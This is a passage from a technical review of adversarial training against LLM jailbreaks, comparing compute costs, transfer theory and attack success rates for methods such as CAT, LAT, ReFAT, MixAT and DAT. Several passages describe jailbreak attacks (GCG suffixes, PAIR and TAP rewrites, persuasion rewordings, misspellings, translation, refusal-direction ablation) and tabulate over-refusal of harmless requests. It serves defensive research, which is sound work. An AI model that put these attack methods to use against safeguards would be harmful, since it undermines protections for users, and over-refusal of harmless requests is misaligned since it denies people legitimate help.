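This holds for Llama 3 and Mistral. For Gemma 7B, the batch size was 8, so the same calculation gives two extra passes and a total of three. The paper lists 1.5 for Gemma too. With a total of three, ReFAT's saving over CAT on Gemma is only 5.5-fold.

Adding forward and backward passes together treats them as using equal compute. That is about right here, because Yu and colleagues trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. According to estimates by He and colleagues, a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass if it also computes gradients for all the weights. Under full fine-tuning, ReFAT's compute saving over R2D2 would therefore fall to about 735-fold.

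The count also covers only harmful requests. About half of the training data is harmless, and none of these methods searches for attacks on it. If half of each batch is harmless, ReFAT's average saving is about 515-fold over R2D2 and 4.8-fold over CAT and LAT. ReFAT clearly uses the least computation of the four by any of these counts, but its advantage over the PGD methods is modest.

### Passes in a whole run

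Xhonneux and colleagues multiplied the passes per update by the length of the run. For R2D2, they assumed 2,000 updates, each with 224 harmless examples and 32 attack prompts:

$$\underbrace{(224+2\cdot32+32\cdot513\cdot5)\cdot2000}_{\text{forward}}+\underbrace{(224+2\cdot32+32\cdot5)\cdot2000}_{\text{backward}}=165{,}632{,}000$$

The same calculation gives 552,960 passes for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT, so the headline 299-fold saving is for CAPO, and CAT's is larger. A single attack takes 2,570 passes with R2D2 and 20 with either continuous method, a ratio of 128.5. The rest of the difference comes mainly from the number of attacks, which is 64,000 for R2D2, 23,040 for CAPO and 6,240 for CAT. The ratio for a whole run therefore reflects both the passes per attack and the number of attacks chosen.

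The estimated saving over R2D2 depends heavily on the assumed size of its training run. Xhonneux and colleagues took R2D2's batch size from the public code, but Mazeika and colleagues describe a much smaller run in their paper, with 8 prompts per update and 500 updates. With those settings, the search takes about 10.3 million passes, and the saving shrinks to about 19-fold for CAPO and 44-fold for CAT. The timings also suggest a smaller run. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 1,568 seconds for one R2D2 update on an A100, so 2,000 updates would take about 870 hours, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' whole run took 128 GPU hours.

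Some passes also take longer than others. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per update for both CAT and CAPO, even though their formulas give 1,536 passes per update for CAPO and 300 for CAT. CAT's passes probably take longer because most of its examples are harmless conversations, which can be much longer than a harmful request. CAT's limit on text length was also twice as high.

### GPU hours

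Sheshadri and colleagues measured both passes and GPU hours. R2D2 used 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training, and LAT combined with embedding perturbations used 9 times as many. R2D2 therefore used 729 times as many passes as the combined method, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. On average, each pass of the combined method took about 20 times as much GPU time as one of R2D2's.

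Parallel processing is the most likely explanation, and Sheshadri and colleagues say their pass count ignores it. The hundreds of candidate suffixes at each GCG step are independent, so a GPU can test many at once. PGD steps have to run one after another because each starts from the result of the last. In addition, nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward passes, whereas PGD needs a backward pass at every step.

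R2D2 ran on eight GPUs and LAT on one. If R2D2 used all eight for the whole run, it took about 4.5 times as long as LAT from start to finish. For a developer with enough hardware, the delay may matter less than you would expect from the pass count, but the GPU time would still cost 36 times as much.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT takes 9 times as much compute as refusal training, and Yu and colleagues report 11 times. For R2D2, their figures are 6,558 and 1,286 times. The first R2D2 figure covers a whole run and the second covers a single update, so differences in run length could account for much of the gap.

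### Arithmetic operations

He and colleagues counted floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications. They estimate that a forward pass takes about 2ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Counting operations can reveal reductions in computation that don't change the number of passes. For example, PGD on a pruned copy takes as many passes as before, but each pass takes fewer operations.

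In this comparison, R2D2 used 5.0 times as much compute as LAT on Qwen 2.5 3B, 5.7 times as much on Pythia-1.4B and 22.5 times as much on Llama 3.1 8B. The gap is much smaller than in the other papers mainly because He and colleagues used a version of R2D2 that reuses its attacks more. In each round, GCG first attacks 200 inputs, taking 11 steps in the first round and three more steps each round after that. The model then trains on 1,600 examples drawn from the growing pool of attacks and from clean data. On Pythia, this averages about two GCG steps per training example, with 128 candidates per step instead of 512, or roughly 250 forward passes per example. That is a tenth of Yu and colleagues' count.

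Model size should have little effect on the ratio, because a larger model increases the compute per pass for R2D2 and LAT alike. Llama's ratio is higher partly because its batch size was 4 instead of 8, which spread the compute for each search over half as many training examples. The smaller batch explains a factor of two, but Llama's ratio is at least four times as high as the other models', and the published settings don't explain the rest.

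He and colleagues' own method used 29.6% fewer FLOPs than LAT on average, but only part of the reduction came from pruning. On Qwen, the total fell from 66.4 to 39.2 trillion operations per example. Their formulas give 46.6 trillion without any pruning, so about three-quarters of the reduction came from a weight update that takes less compute and from perturbing layer 18 instead of layer 8, which shortens every backward pass. On Llama, the formulas give 139.7 trillion without pruning, almost exactly the 139.8 trillion in the paper, so the published figure doesn't seem to include any reduction from the pruned copy.

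FLOPs don't translate directly into time either. He and colleagues timed their method on two of the models. On Pythia, a training step took 31.8% less time than with LAT, close to the estimated saving of 31.5%. On Qwen, the estimate was 41%, but the step took only 12.7% less time. They attribute the difference to fixed overhead, such as starting operations on the GPU and moving data in memory. Peak memory use fell more, by 57% on Pythia and by 74% on Qwen, where it went from 56 to 15 gigabytes.

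## Why robustness to activation perturbations carries over to text, and where it stops

Most of the methods that use less compute train a model on internal states that no text could produce, yet the trained models often resist text attacks. A simple condition would guarantee this resistance, but current training methods don't meet it.

### A sufficient condition

Split the model at some layer, as in LAT, so that a turns text into activations and r turns activations into a reply. Let 𝒜(x) be the text attacks that someone could make from a harmful request x. The model is safe against all of them if both of these statements are true:

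$$\|a_\theta(x')-a_\theta(x)\|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every attack }x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)$$

$$r_\theta\big(a_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\ \text{begins a refusal for every}\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

Every attack then lands within a distance ε of the original request, and the model refuses everywhere within that distance. (The attack and the request need the same number of tokens. A suffix attack fits if x already contains filler tokens where the suffix will go.)

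Training aims at refusal throughout the region but can't establish it. PGD finds one damaging perturbation for each request, and the loss there is only a lower bound on the worst loss in the region:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta_{\text{PGD}})\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(\delta)$$

Training lowers the loss under the training attack, but the worst-case loss doesn't have to fall too. In the image networks that suffered catastrophic overfitting, it rose sharply while the loss under the training attack fell. Even a model that refused throughout the region around every training request could still fail on a new request.

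The distance requirement is further from being met. CAT lets each embedding move by 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding length in the 7-billion-parameter models. If two embeddings have that average length and are at right angles, the distance between them is √2, or about 1.41, times that length. Replacing one token with the other would therefore move the embedding about 19 to 28 times as far as the limit allows, and a rewritten request replaces nearly all of its tokens. Distances may differ at inner layers, but Sheshadri and colleagues chose their limits there by trying different values, so those limits aren't based on how far real attacks move the activations.

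Raising ε until the region includes the attacks would also require the model to refuse harmless requests, because a large enough region around a harmful request contains harmless requests of the same length.

The condition therefore can't explain why CAT works. GCG replaces whole tokens, so its prompts lie far outside the region that CAT trains on, yet CAT sharply reduces GCG's success rate. Training must change how the model responds well beyond that region.

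### A theory from in-context learning

Fu and Wang try to explain this transfer in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (ICLR 2026). They start from the set-up that Fu and colleagues used to study short suffixes, in which a one-layer transformer receives N example pairs, each a vector x and a number y, and predicts y for a new x.

Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix W, which multiplies each x before the attention layer receives it. This lets them separate two kinds of perturbation. In training, the attacker may move the embedding of every example by up to ε, as in CAT. In testing, the attacker has to change the inputs themselves, and may move the last M vectors by up to ρ each. The inputs stand for text, so the question becomes whether training on the first kind of perturbation limits the error under the second. Their bound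 on that error is

$$\mathcal{R}\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The notation 𝒪 hides constant factors. The fraction grows with the number and size of the attacker's changes and shrinks as the training radius ε grows. With two singular values of 1, and leaving out the attack factor, it is 2/(1 + 1) = 1 for ε = 1 and 2/(1 + 16) ≈ 0.12 for ε = 2. Fu and Wang conclude that this explains why CAT protects against text attacks.

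The bound is weaker than that conclusion. In the proof, the 𝒪(1) term equals the average of y². No attack can change the answer of a model that always outputs 0, and its error is half that average because the definition of the error includes a factor of ½. So however large ε is, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the trained model does better than one that always outputs 0. In the formula for the trained model, predictions also shrink towards 0 as ε grows if the embedding matrix is fixed, which is like a chatbot becoming robust by refusing everything.

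But training changes the embedding matrix, and the theorem doesn't rule out that doubling ε would lead training to double all the singular values. The numerator and denominator of the fraction would then both grow 16-fold, leaving the bound unchanged.

The result also depends on several other assumptions that don't hold for a deployed chatbot. The inputs are random vectors from a normal distribution, and the model has a single layer without the non-linear steps of a real transformer. The proof replaces the training loss with an upper bound that can be minimised exactly, so it doesn't account for the weakness of PGD. The attacker can shift existing examples by a limited amount but can't reword the prompt as PAIR does. An error in this model is a wrong number, and nothing in the model corresponds to a choice between refusing and complying.

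### The change to CAT

The bound also depends on how even the singular values are. Two values of 1 give a fraction of 1 when ε = 1, whereas values of 1.5 and 0.5, with the same average, give about 4.8. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the spread of the singular values of the chatbot's embedding matrix:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER-CAT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i\big(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma\big)^2$$

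Here σ̄ is the average singular value and β sets the strength of the penalty. The method, called embedding-regularized CAT (ER-CAT), was compared with CAT on six models, using 100 harmful requests and six attacks. The table gives the success rates of two of the attacks. The win rate, a measure of usefulness, is the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge prefers the model's answer to an older model's, corrected for length.

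| Model | GCG: CAT | GCG: ER-CAT | PAIR: CAT | PAIR: ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
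| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

By these measures, ER-CAT never improved both robustness and usefulness over CAT on the same model. It made Vicuna and Mistral more useful but less robust than CAT did, and the other four models more robust but less useful. The tradeoff was good on Vicuna and Llama 2 but poor on Llama 3.1, which lost 16 points of win rate and gained about one point of robustness.

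It is also unclear whether the penalty caused these differences. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and a lower weight could by itself make a model more useful and less robust. They didn't report a run with the lower weight and no penalty. Changing β between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect, which they attribute to how their optimiser rescales gradients. All the runs used the same ε of 0.05, so the experiments don't test the theorem's main prediction, that a larger radius gives more protection.

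### MixAT

If training works best near the prompts it starts from, a trainer can start from more places. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, first rewrite the harmful request and then run PGD on the embeddings of the rewritten version. The set of allowed alterations is

$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\big\{\,x'+\delta\;:\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\big\}$$

where ℛ(x) contains rewordings of x. These come from PAP, an attack in which a language model rephrases a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. PAP needs no gradient search, so the rewordings take little compute. By default, half of the training batches use reworded requests and half use the originals, all with embedding perturbations.

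The researchers compared MixAT with CAT, with training on the rewordings alone, and with DualAT, a variant that uses both the rewordings and the embedding perturbations but never on the same prompt.

They also report how often at least one attack in their collection succeeds:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{A}\;c\big(f_\theta(A(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

The maximum is 1 if any attack A obtains the harmful behaviour for request xᵢ, and 0 otherwise. This represents an attacker who tries every attack on the list. If three attacks each succeed on 10% of requests, the combined rate is 10% if they all succeed on the same requests and 30% if they never overlap. Adding an attack can raise the rate but never lower it, so the rate means little without the list of attacks. The seven attacks here are the plain request, PAP, PAIR, GCG, AutoDAN, human-written jailbreaks, and TAP, which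 resembles PAIR but explores several branches of rewrites.

The first five numeric columns in the table are attack success rates on 40 HarmBench requests. The last column shows how many of the 250 harmless requests in XSTest the model answered.

| Model and training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | At least one | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
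| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, rewordings only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 45.0% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 30.0% | 70.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
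| Llama 3 8B, rewordings only | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, DualAT | 10.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 0.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |

CAT and training on rewordings fail in nearly opposite ways. CAT stops most GCG attacks but leaves Llama 3 as vulnerable to PAIR as before. Training on rewordings protects well against PAP and PAIR, but more than half of GCG attacks still succeed on both models. Each method alone therefore leaves a combined attack success rate of about 70% or more, although either would look strong if tested only on an attack it handles well.

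MixAT did well against PAIR and TAP even though it trained only on PAP's rewordings. All three attacks use a language model to write fluent requests, so this is transfer between similar kinds of attack. The combined attack success rate also fell on larger models, to 15% on Qwen 2.5 14B and 7.5% on the 32B version, but it stayed at 52.5% on Mistral-7B.

Over-refusal remains a serious problem. After training with MixAT, Llama 3 answered only 40% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and no Qwen model trained with any version of MixAT answered more than 48%.

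The results also vary from run to run. Three PAIR attacks on the same CAT-trained Zephyr model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of requests. Three MixAT training runs gave XSTest scores from 62.8% to 88.4%. The large gap between CAT and MixAT is still reliable. On 240 requests, the combined success rate of all attacks except GCG and the human-written jailbreaks was 56.2% against CAT and 6.7% against MixAT.

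### Which parts of MixAT matter

Dékány and colleagues varied the share of batches that used reworded requests when training Zephyr. With no such batches, which is a shorter version of CAT, at least one attack succeeded on 75% of requests. With one batch in ten, the rate fell to 22.5%. Higher shares gave rates between 5% and 20%, with no clear trend. When every batch used rewordings, the model complied with 7.5% of plain harmful requests, perhaps because it no longer saw them in training.

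MixAT had a lower combined rate than DualAT at eight of the nine shares tested with both. Both methods use the same two ingredients, so where the perturbation is placed seems to matter. DualAT teaches the model to refuse a rewording exactly as written, while MixAT also trains on damaging perturbations around it.

Another version prepared all the training attacks in advance against the original model. The combined rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for both models.) This could be because the embedding perturbations no longer targeted the model's weak points once training had changed it, or because the rewordings were less varied, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

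The main remaining weakness was against GCG. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training batches, with a 100-step search for each, cut GCG's success rate to 2.5% on both models, but raised the training time on Zephyr from about 2 hours to 16 on one H200 GPU. Without GCG, MixAT finished sooner than CAT, in 4 hours instead of 6 hours 40 minutes on two A100s, which are older GPUs. It was faster only because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, as each MixAT step took about 50% longer.

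### Distributional adversarial training

MixAT gets its variety from a list of persuasion strategies. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that lack of variety is the main problem with adversarial training, and they try to solve it more generally. Their examples are models that refuse a request but comply when someone puts it in the past tense or translates it into a language rare in the training data. Such prompts are ordinary text of a kind that the safety training missed, and nobody has to optimise them against a particular model.

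In their terms, the average worst-case loss in the min-max problem should cover all the harmful requests people might make:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

where q is the distribution of real prompts and their harmful answers. In practice, training averages over a fixed set of prompts. It can therefore go wrong in two ways. An optimisation error occurs when the search misses the worst δ near a prompt, and an approximation error occurs when the prompts represent q badly. Hu and colleagues say that earlier methods dealt with the optimisation error and neglected the approximation error.

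Distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses a diffusion language model to get more representative prompts. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, but a diffusion model starts from masked text and can fill in any part of it, so given a harmful answer, it can fill in prompts that might have led to it. The researchers generated 1,000 candidates for each request in the HarmBench training set, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 per request that produced the most harmful replies. They then applied CAT to the resulting 1,600 prompts.

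The diffusion model's prompts were more varied than GCG's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.178 between their sentence embeddings. They also worked more often on models other than the one they were made for, which fits the idea that they exploit a gap common to many models.

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. If the loss always lies between −B and B, then

$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big|\le 2B\tau$$

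Here ℛ_diff is the same average with prompts from the diffusion model, and τ is the average distance between the real and generated prompt distributions. This distance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. At τ = 1 the bound is trivial, since two such averages can never differ by more than 2B. Hu and colleagues assume τ is small but don't measure it. The theorem also covers all the prompts the diffusion model generates, whereas training used only the 16 most harmful of every 1,000, which follow a different distribution.

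### What each part of DAT contributes

The researchers tested on 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. Besides GCG and PAIR, the attacks included Best-of-N, which uses random misspellings, and inpainting, which uses prompts from a diffusion model. In the success rates below, a request counts as broken if any of an attack's attempts worked. "Diffusion prompts only" means training on the generated prompts without embedding perturbations.

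| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
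| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

On Llama 3, the embedding perturbations provide nearly all the protection against Best-of-N, and the generated prompts provide nearly all the protection against inpainting. DAT's combined rate is so much lower because only DAT uses both.

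Inpainting is a favourable test for DAT, because the same generation method produced its training prompts. R2D2 had a similar advantage against GCG. Inpainting also accounts for almost all of DAT's lead in the combined rate. On Llama 3, DAT was somewhat better than CAT against PAIR and somewhat worse against GCG, with differences of four or five requests in 100. On Qwen, PAIR's success rate fell from 14% with CAT to zero with DAT, but DAT used 40 PGD steps and CAT used 20, so the new prompts may not account for the whole drop.

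Increasing the number of diffusion prompts per training request from 1 to 16 reduced inpainting's success rate on Llama 3 from 54% to 22%, while the XSTest score stayed at around 40%. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 candidates instead of the 16 most effective. Inpainting then succeeded 61% of the time at an equal level of over-refusal.

### Weak perturbations or too few kinds of prompt

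Some failures may remain after CAT because the perturbations are too weak or because the prompts being perturbed are too similar to one another.

A larger size limit evidently isn't enough. Hu and colleagues set the limit in their CAT baseline so high that it had no effect, and inpainting still succeeded on 88% of requests. A likely reason is that PGD succeeds close to its starting point, so it never reaches the distant region where a rewritten request lies. Schwinn and colleagues, for example, needed only about nine passes to make Llama 2 comply by changing its embeddings. A stronger search from the same starting point may just find another weak point nearby.

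Training on more kinds of prompt isn't enough either. Models trained on rewordings or diffusion prompts without perturbations remained vulnerable to attacks that scramble or add tokens. GCG succeeded 52.5% of the time in one set of tests on Llama 3, and Best-of-N succeeded 88% of the time in the other. Fluent rewrites therefore succeed mostly because training lacks some kinds of prompt, while token-level attacks succeed mostly because it lacks perturbations.

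It is harder to tell whether variety itself helps against rewrites, because the added prompts were also effective attacks. Comparing the best and worst diffusion prompts shows that effectiveness matters a great deal. The gain from going from one prompt to 16 is better evidence for variety. If the single prompt was the most effective one, the other 15 were weaker on average, yet adding them still more than halved the attack success rate.

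MixAT is hard to reconcile with the coverage explanation. Hu and colleagues suggest that it fails against inpainting because it trains on attacks optimised against one model, such as GCG. But only 10% of the training batches in that version used GCG, while 45% used persuasive rewordings, which are not optimised against a model. The forty persuasion strategies evidently leave out whatever the diffusion prompts exploit. Training that covers one kind of rewrite may not cover another, and the same could be true of DAT.

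Neither team tested the past-tense or translated requests that motivate the argument. Other methods give mixed evidence on languages. ReFAT failed on some suffixes that made the model reply in Italian, while DeepRefusal made models more resistant to translated requests. Target-free LAT is instead designed to find variety in the behaviours that perturbations cause inside the model.

A cleaner test would train two models on separate sets of prompts that are equal in size and equally effective against the original model. One set would contain a single kind of rewrite and the other many kinds. The test would then attack both models with a kind of rewrite that neither set includes.

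## Side-by-side comparisons and how strong their tests are

Attack success rates can differ widely between papers, even for the same attack, training method and model. Against Llama 3 8B trained with CAT, the PAIR attack succeeded on 70% of requests in the MixAT tests, 13% in the DAT tests and 16.1% in Yu and colleagues' tests. The three teams used different requests, and they didn't all run CAT with the same settings. Three studies, two on chatbots and one on text classifiers, trained models with several methods and attacked them all in the same way. They are therefore a better guide to whether a substitute that needs less compute protects a model as well as a text search does.

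### ReFAT, LAT, CAT and R2D2 on chatbots

Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with three other methods on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench. They trained the R2D2 and CAT models themselves on the same data as ReFAT, but for LAT they used a version of Llama 3 that Sheshadri and colleagues had released.

The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three judges. The "plain" column covers only unaltered HarmBench requests. The last column shows the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

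| Model and training | Plain | GCG | PAIR | Ablation | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, R2D2 | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 90.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT (downloaded) | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 98.0% |
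| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 41.1% | 63.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 13.5% | 57.5% | 43.4% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| Mistral-7B, R2D2 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 39.5% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 9.7% | 19.9% | 45.7% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 5.8% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 28.7% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
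| Gemma 7B, refusal training | 5.1% | 54.7% | 29.5% | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B, CAT | 4.4% | 14.9% | 14.8% | 64.4% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 7B, ReFAT | 5.2% | 11.6% | 8.8% | 18.8% | 88.7% |

On Llama 3, LAT was the best of the four methods against GCG and the worst against PAIR. ReFAT was the best against PAIR but third against GCG. On the other two models, ReFAT beat CAT by 3.3 points against GCG. Its lead against PAIR was much larger on Mistral, where PAIR succeeded on 21.8% of requests after ReFAT and 45.7% after CAT.

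ReFAT's biggest lead is against ablation, which it trained on and the other methods did not. The CAT result also differs from the one in the fail-closed study, where the same kind of attack never worked on Llama 3. The CAT model in that study refused most XSTest requests, whereas the one here answered 96.6%, so the two teams seem to have produced a cautious and a permissive version of the same defence.

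Yu and colleagues also ran AutoDAN, which is a poor test of Llama 3. It succeeded on 2.1% of requests to the original model, whereas plain HarmBench requests succeeded 10.4% of the time. Even if every plain AdvBench request had failed, the plain success rate over all 400 requests would have been 5.2%. Because an attacker would have done better without AutoDAN, its success rates of 0.1% to 1.3% after adversarial training are weak evidence about the defences. The comparison is more useful on Mistral, where AutoDAN succeeded 77.4% of the time before training, 27.4% after R2D2, 28.5% after ReFAT and 32.4% after CAT.

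As with ReFAT, the XSTest scores may overstate the performance of the other methods that Yu and colleagues trained on the same data. These scores also come from the same three judges, which are designed to assess whether answers are harmful, not whether a model has refused a harmless request.

### The same methods on text classifiers

He and colleagues compared R2D2, CAT and LAT with their own method, which searches for perturbations on a pruned copy of the model. They used two attacks, GCG and one that tries up to 500 random suffixes. An attack succeeds if a ten-token suffix flips a correct label. They tested all three models on film reviews, but only Pythia on spam and on PasswordMatch, an artificial task with very short inputs, using 100 examples per task.

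| Task and model | Attack | Original | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | Pruned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Llama 3.1 8B | GCG | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| Reviews, Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 93% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 5% |
| Reviews, Qwen 2.5 3B | GCG | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
| Reviews, Qwen 2.5 3B | Random | 98% | 7% | 3% | 6% | 38% |
| Reviews, Pythia-1.4B | GCG | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% | 33% |
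| Reviews, Pythia-1.4B | Random | 73% | 5% | 4% | 1% | 14% |
| Spam, Pythia-1.4B | GCG | 96% | 11% | – | 29% | 8% |
| Spam, Pythia-1.4B | Random | 55% | 3% | – | 11% | 2% |
| PasswordMatch, Pythia-1.4B | GCG | 92% | 4% | – | 88% | 52% |
| PasswordMatch, Pythia-1.4B | Random | 92% | 0% | – | 51% | 52% |

LAT resisted GCG better than the other methods did on film reviews, but the ranking changed with the task. On spam, R2D2 and the pruned search did clearly better than LAT. On PasswordMatch, LAT gave almost no protection against GCG, while R2D2 stopped nearly every attack. PasswordMatch inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so a ten-token suffix changes a large part of the text. He and colleagues suggest that training on perturbed activations transfers poorly to suffixes about as long as the prompt.

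Besides the difference in perturbations, LAT updated all the model's weights, whereas CAT trained small added matrices on a compressed copy of the model. For LAT, the researchers tried several layers and perturbation sizes, reported the best combination, and perturbed only the last 20 tokens to match the attacks in the test. These choices probably helped LAT on the film reviews.

The researchers stopped R2D2 after four to seven rounds, depending on the available compute, and say that more rounds might have improved it. On Llama, they also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the value for the other models, because accuracy on ordinary reviews would otherwise have collapsed. The smaller updates may explain much of the 58% success rate there. But R2D2 may also have had an advantage. According to the paper, the examples R2D2 attacked during training came from the same set as the test examples.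 If so, R2D2 had already trained on attacked versions of some test reviews and still did worst on Llama.

### Seven attacks on three chatbots

The most recent of the three comparisons, from October 2026, is by Chen and colleagues, who developed target-free LAT. They trained models with it and with targeted LAT, ReFAT, DeepRefusal and DAT, but not with R2D2 or CAT.

Their measure is the average StrongREJECT score multiplied by 100. StrongREJECT rates how harmful each reply is from 0 to 1. Because the measure is an average rather than a success rate, a result of 20 could mean that one request in five got a fully harmful answer or that every request got a slightly harmful one.

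The table shows four of the seven attacks, including TAP, which is related to PAIR. The "average" column is calculated from the published scores for all seven. The over-refusal column shows how often the model refused harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from OR-Bench.

| Model and training | GCG | TAP | Translated requests | Requests disguised as code | Average | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
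| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 49.9 | 34.3 | 15.8 | 23.3 | 29.4 | 5.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 19.9 | 10.2 | 21.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ReFAT | 6.2 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 18.9 | 8.9 | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepRefusal | 5.0 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 9.0 | 18.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, DAT | 4.0 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 19.4 | 8.7 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, target-free LAT | 1.3 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 12.5% |
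| Llama 3 8B, original | 29.8 | 21.2 | 10.0 | 22.3 | 15.7 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 6.6 | 38.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, ReFAT | 5.7 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 29.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal | 4.0 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 19.1 | 6.7 | 32.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 3.3 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 19.0 | 6.3 | 27.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, target-free LAT | 2.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.3 | 65.5 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 50.8 | 1.2% |
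| Mistral-7B, targeted LAT | 9.7 | 19.3 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 12.7 | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 8.9 | 17.6 | 10.7 | 22.3 | 12.1 | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B, DeepRefusal | 8.2 | 18.3 | 10.2 | 22.0 | 11.9 | 3.9% |
| Mistral-7B, DAT | 7.9 | 14.1 | 9.9 | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.3% |
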